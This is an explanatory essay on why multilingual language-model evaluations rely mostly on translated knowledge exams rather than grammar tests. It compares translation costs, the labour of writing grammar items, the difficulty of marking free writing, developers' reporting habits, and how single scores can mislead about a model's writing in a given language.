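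People have done better than models on at least one other grammar test. Researchers who tested models on Irish, which M-GATE does not cover, report in an RTÉ article that fluent speakers beat every model on all the grammatical tasks. GPT-5, the best model, did 17% worse than the speakers. Open-source models did roughly 40% worse and were about as accurate as a coin toss, although nobody is reported to have chosen the sentences to mislead them.

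## Why knowledge tests are built and reported more often

*M-GATE* covers the grammar of 30 languages, so a broad grammar test is possible. Yet Anthropic and Google DeepMind support their multilingual claims mainly with exam questions. Benchmark builders usually explain how they made a test, but rarely why they did not make a different one. Some reasons for the imbalance are therefore documented, while others are inferences from costs, habits and incentives.

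### Answer keys and cheap translation

An exam question comes with a correct answer that somebody has already checked. A program can translate the question, and the letter of the right option stays the same. Translation doesn't work for grammar items because it can remove the error being tested. Google Translate, for example, would probably turn "the dogs in my room is sleeping" into a correct Greek sentence.

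Machine translation is also cheap. According to *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.1 translated 3,975 mathematics problems into 20 languages for less than $50. *MInfoVisQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about charts and tables, estimates that Google's service would translate 128 items into 23 languages for about $40. Professional translators charge far more. For *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a project in eight African languages, researchers paid a firm $11,232 to translate 688 medical questions from MMLU. Xuan and colleagues report that MMLU-ProX cost nearly $80,000 in total, including expert checks and model testing.

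| What the money paid for | Total | Per question in each language |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems, GPT-5.1, 20 languages | Under $50 | Under 0.1 cents |
| Chart and table questions, Google, 23 languages | $40 | 1.4 cents |
| MMLU-ProX, all costs, 29 languages | $80,000 | 23 cents |
| Medical questions, professionals, 8 languages | $11,232 | $2.04 |

The last figure assumes that the fee covered all eight languages.

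Test builders give cost as a reason. Ingimundarson and colleagues describe machine translation as a common choice for smaller languages because human work is slow and expensive. Three of them, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, reviewed questions from machine-translated tests. They judged fewer than 10% of 28 MMLU questions to be valid, and none of 250 from HellaSwag, a test of common sense. In a science test, the translation had renamed Louis Pasteur "Louis Guðmundsson". The MMLU sample is small and the three often disagreed about it, but they found no severely flawed items in a sample of 109 from the one test that people had translated and localized.

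Ease of translation explains more of the imbalance than answer keys do. A chemistry question can be translated into dozens of languages for a few cents, but a question about Korean pronunciation is of no use in Swahili. Language exams have answer keys too, and Kim and colleagues took all 1,524 of their Korean grammar questions from official exams.

### The same questions in every language

The wish to compare scores across languages is the best-documented explanation, because benchmark builders state it as their own aim. Xuan and colleagues used the same 11,829 questions in every language so that they could compare scores directly, and they report gaps between languages of up to 24.3%. Vintar and colleagues say that researchers still translate the major English benchmarks so that results can be compared internationally. Hupkes and Bogoychev had new local questions written for each language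 because translated text differs from native text, but even they paid for translations to get parallel data.

A grammar test cannot offer the same comparison, because each language has its own rules. But many people do not need that comparison. A Czech publisher choosing between two models needs to know which writes better Czech, and a test with only Czech sentences can help.

A test can allow comparison between languages without testing knowledge. M-GATE's translation test, for example, uses the same English sentences for all 29 target languages. The wish to compare languages explains why builders like parallel tests, but not why developers so often choose exams over other parallel tests.

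### The labour of writing grammar items

M-GATE needed three linguists for each language, all with at least five years of professional experience. Every error had to be indisputable under the language's official rules, which ruled out matters of style, contested usage and rules from very recent reforms. In Tamil, Korean and Arabic, too few sentences passed the checks, so the linguists had to write more. This work may have discouraged other teams from building similar tests, but that is an inference.

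Checking finished items can take little time and money. For *UrBLiMP* (2025), a set of Urdu minimal pairs, 17 native speakers, four of them linguists, each spent about an hour checking items. For *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024), researchers paid 50 speakers 10 yuan each to check a sample, about $70 in total. These figures exclude the time spent designing the pairs.

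A grammar item costs far more than a translated question, but a whole grammar test may not cost far more than a translated test, because it can be much smaller. Suppose a linguist takes ten minutes to write each of 150 sentences, two colleagues take two minutes each to check it, and all of them earn $50 an hour. The work would take 35 hours and cost $1,750 per language. These numbers are invented, and finding sentences that mislead several models probably takes longer. For comparison, MMLU-ProX cost about $2,760 per language.

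Large knowledge tests need people too. *MuBench* (2025), a collection of tests in 61 languages, cost about $57,000 to translate with GPT-4o and another $31,000 for human checks, or about 1,950 hours of work at $16 an hour. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) describes multilingual benchmarks in general as expensive and slow to build and run. The main shortage may be of qualified people, since a team that wants three linguists for each of 30 languages has to find 90.

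Grammar tests that can be built automatically are the clearest evidence that a shortage of linguists cannot explain why developers do not report such tests. Jumelet and colleagues made agreement tests for 101 languages from text that other people had already annotated, and ScaLA needs only a treebank. These tests are narrow, and some contain faulty items.

Builders might also save labour by having language models check the items. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tests this on 348 English pairs, each rated by about 20 people, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each judged by 12 native speakers. Three models from different developers validated the same pairs. Benchmarks validated this way are easier for the models that take them, probably because the checking models reject pairs they misjudge, and other models tend to misjudge the same ones. Grammar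 tests therefore still need speakers of the language to check the items.

### Judging free writing

A program can mark a multiple-choice exam in Hausa without any knowledge of Hausa. Marking an essay is much harder, as *MUG-Eval* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) explains. Comparing the essay with a reference text requires someone to write the reference, and it can penalize good answers that use different words. A language model can act as judge, but its marking is limited by its ability in the language, and earlier research found such judges less reliable in low-resource languages and non-Latin scripts.

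This difficulty shaped the design of M-GATE, which asks only whether a sentence contains an error, not what the error is. A single run tests 82 configurations on 3,000 sentences, producing 246,000 answers. The researchers considered it infeasible for linguists to read an explanation for each answer, and they did not trust a language model to do so.

Song and colleagues try to avoid the problem by having two copies of a model talk to each other. In one of their three tasks, one copy receives a secret word, such as "comet". The other sees a list of 100 candidates and asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions in a language such as Japanese. The first copy answers in English. A program checks that the questions are in the right language and that the final guess is correct, so nobody has to read the Japanese.

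The test covered eight models in 30 languages. GPT-4o found the word 72.6% of the time in high-resource languages and 44.8% in low-resource ones, while Llama 3.1-8B found it 12.6% and 5.0% of the time. The method could extend to the roughly 2,100 languages that the language-checking program supports.

Its weakness is that it tests whether communication succeeds, not how good the language is. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a model writing minimal but usable text scores the same as one writing rich, natural text. A Greek question containing παύσους instead of παύσης would probably still get the right answer, especially from a copy of the model that made the mistake. The researchers read 160 of GPT-4o's conversations in English and Korean but did not have people assess the other 28 languages.

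Free writing is hard to mark, which explains why there are few tests of it. This difficulty is a weaker explanation for the neglect of grammar, because programs can also mark minimal pairs and single word forms. Perros and colleagues scored every answer in MORFES automatically, including the word forms that models wrote themselves.

### English as the starting point

Vintar and colleagues observe that the benchmarks most used on leaderboards are "without exception in English", and that many tests in other languages are adaptations of them. Basic grammar tests hardly distinguish good models in English any more. Llama and Gemma, for example, both got about 99% of MultiBLiMP's English pairs right. A developer comparing strong models in English has little reason to include such a test, and the usual English tests contain nothing on grammar when they are adapted for Greek or Icelandic. The tests'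 English origin is documented, but it is an inference that developers left out grammar because it was too easy in English.

Developers drop tests that have become too easy. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came without scores on MMLU or MATH-500, an older mathematics test, and that recent reports favour harder tests. It cautions that a missing score can have other causes, such as cost or marketing.

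Developers sometimes keep publishing scores for a test even when their strongest models score almost the same on it, as Anthropic does with Global-MMLU. English grammar tests can also be made difficult. The English sentences in M-GATE, for example, test dangling modifiers and the subjunctive in "it is important that he go".

The explanation has some support from local teams, which more often include grammar when they choose tests for their own language. Two of the six tests on Miðeind's Icelandic leaderboard cover grammatical errors and inflection. In the inflection test, a model must inflect 300 pairs of adjectives and nouns in all four cases, singular and plural, a task that would make little sense in English.

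### What developers choose to publish

A score is more useful to a customer if rival models have been scored on the same test. This gives developers a reason to copy each other's choice of tests, and those choices do overlap. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collected the benchmarks in five recent release reports, from Anthropic, OpenAI and three Chinese companies, and kept those that appeared in at least two reports. It assumed that the developers had chosen these tests independently because they considered them important. Imitation could produce the same overlap, and a list of shared tests cannot show which explanation is correct.

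Evaluation software could reinforce the habit of reporting knowledge tests, because a test that is already installed takes less work to run. But there is little direct evidence that this determines what developers report, and the software can also run grammar tests. Perros and colleagues ran MORFES in the lm-evaluation-harness, a common program for testing language models, and EuroEval includes ScaLA.

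Selective reporting is a rival explanation. *GardenBench* (2026) describes how developers can publish the benchmarks on which their models do well and omit the others. A best score of 0.36 on M-GATE would look poor on a product page, even if the sentences were chosen for their difficulty. However, M-GATE appeared only in August 2026, so it cannot explain earlier omissions. Developers also seldom mention MultiBLiMP, although their models would have scored well on it, at least in widely used languages. Habit therefore seems more likely than concealment, though neither is documented.

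### Fluent text and hidden errors

M-GATE argues that a model's grammar needs testing even if the model writes Finnish like a native speaker, because it can still accept a sentence that breaks vowel harmony, the rule that makes the vowels of a Finnish ending match those of the word. "In the house" is *talossa*, for example, but "in the forest" is *metsässä*. People who read a smooth paragraph by the model may see no need for such a test.

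The argument explains how a weakness could escape notice, but it does not show what developers were thinking. An Icelandic case comes closer to showing this. Ingimundarson and colleagues point out that researchers increasingly build tests in languages they do not speak, and give the example of GAMBIT+, a test of gender bias in translation. Its makers used a Claude model to write pairs of Icelandic sentences that were supposed to differ only in the gender of a job title. Icelandic mostly uses masculine titles for everyone, so the model invented feminine ones, including one for a female writer. A second Claude model then approved about 87% of the Icelandic pairs, although any Icelandic speaker would have noticed the invented words.

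In widely used languages, though, fluent text is usually a fair sign of good grammar. The best models judged nearly all of M-GATE's easier sentences correctly. Leaving out a basic grammar test probably does little harm in German but much more in Northern Sami, where Gemma got more than a quarter of the agreement pairs wrong.

### The case for knowledge tests

For many purposes, correct answers matter more than correct grammar. Someone who asks about a dose of medicine needs the right number, even if the sentence is clumsy. The Estonian volunteers' preferences also followed exam scores more closely than scores for correcting grammar.

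Users' requests only partly support this. In the six languages that Wu and colleagues examined, common-sense reasoning and programming were usually among the three most frequent kinds of request, and mathematics made up 3 to 7%. But writing was the most frequent in all six, and a letter to a landlord, for example, needs good grammar as well as correct facts.

Knowledge scores also correlate with many other abilities. Song and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between Global-MMLU and their word-guessing game, and at least 0.85 with their other two tasks. GreekMMLU ranked the Greek models in almost the same order as the test of writing word forms. A developer with money for only one test could reasonably argue that an exam gives a rough idea of a model's other abilities. However, these correlations partly reflect the wide range of models tested, and the word-guessing game does not test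 grammar.

Answering a factual question also requires some reading. When Romanou and colleagues asked questions whose answers are the same everywhere, all 19 open-weight models did worse in the original languages than in English. The gap ranged from 1.2 points for Gemma 4-31B to 17.2 for Mistral-7B. Exams can therefore show that a model reads a language badly, particularly if the tester also asks the questions in English.

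### When one score stands for a language

A person who chooses a model by its exam score may get one that writes worse. In Estonian tests, Qwen2-72B did much better than the small Estonian version of Llama on exams but far worse on case forms. A publisher who wanted Estonian text could easily make this mistake, though these results don't show that any has.

One overall score can mislead even someone who cares only about facts. On INCLUDE-2.0, Qwen3-32B scored 58.6% overall and Llama 3.1-70B scored 54.5%, but on facts found mainly in local sources, Llama scored 45.3% and Qwen scored 43.1%. The difference is small, but it would give a museum that wanted answers about local instruments and customs a reason to prefer Llama.

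Developers also use these scores to decide how to train models. *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (2025) studies how much text in each language a model should learn from. Its tests include MMLU-style exams in Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese, Global-MMLU, and the FLORES translation test. Translation requires a model to write, so grammar somewhat affects the results. But a developer who chose the mixture by exam scores alone would favour text that taught the model facts, because text that only improved its inflection would barely raise the scores.

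Ingimundarson and colleagues warn that flawed tests can do harm once developers train models to score well on them, and that a model could learn to favour the unnatural phrasing of translated questions. They did not measure this harm, so it remains an inference. Developers can at least use a separate grammar score to see what to work on, as the makers of the Polish Bielik models did with PLCC's grammar category.

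Wu and colleagues describe a cycle in which models do badly in low-resource languages, so researchers work on other languages where progress is easier to show, and the gap grows. The same could happen with grammar, because researchers have no grammar score to improve in a language without a grammar test.

Claims of language support are the best-documented case. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open Swiss models, presents results on two sets of INCLUDE questions, covering 44 and 45 languages, as showing "strong multilingual capability". The larger model scored 57.0% on the first set, more than any other fully open model in the comparison. This is good evidence that it has learned more of the exam material than those models have, but much weaker evidence of how well it writes in the 44 languages.

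Evidence from a single translated exam can be even weaker. Uppadhyay and colleagues warn of contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that contamination in one language can raise scores in another. A model that had memorized the English MMLU might therefore answer its questions in Igbo from memory. If that exam were the only test in Igbo, the score would be poor evidence that the model could reason about the subject, and even poorer evidence of its ability to use Igbo grammar.
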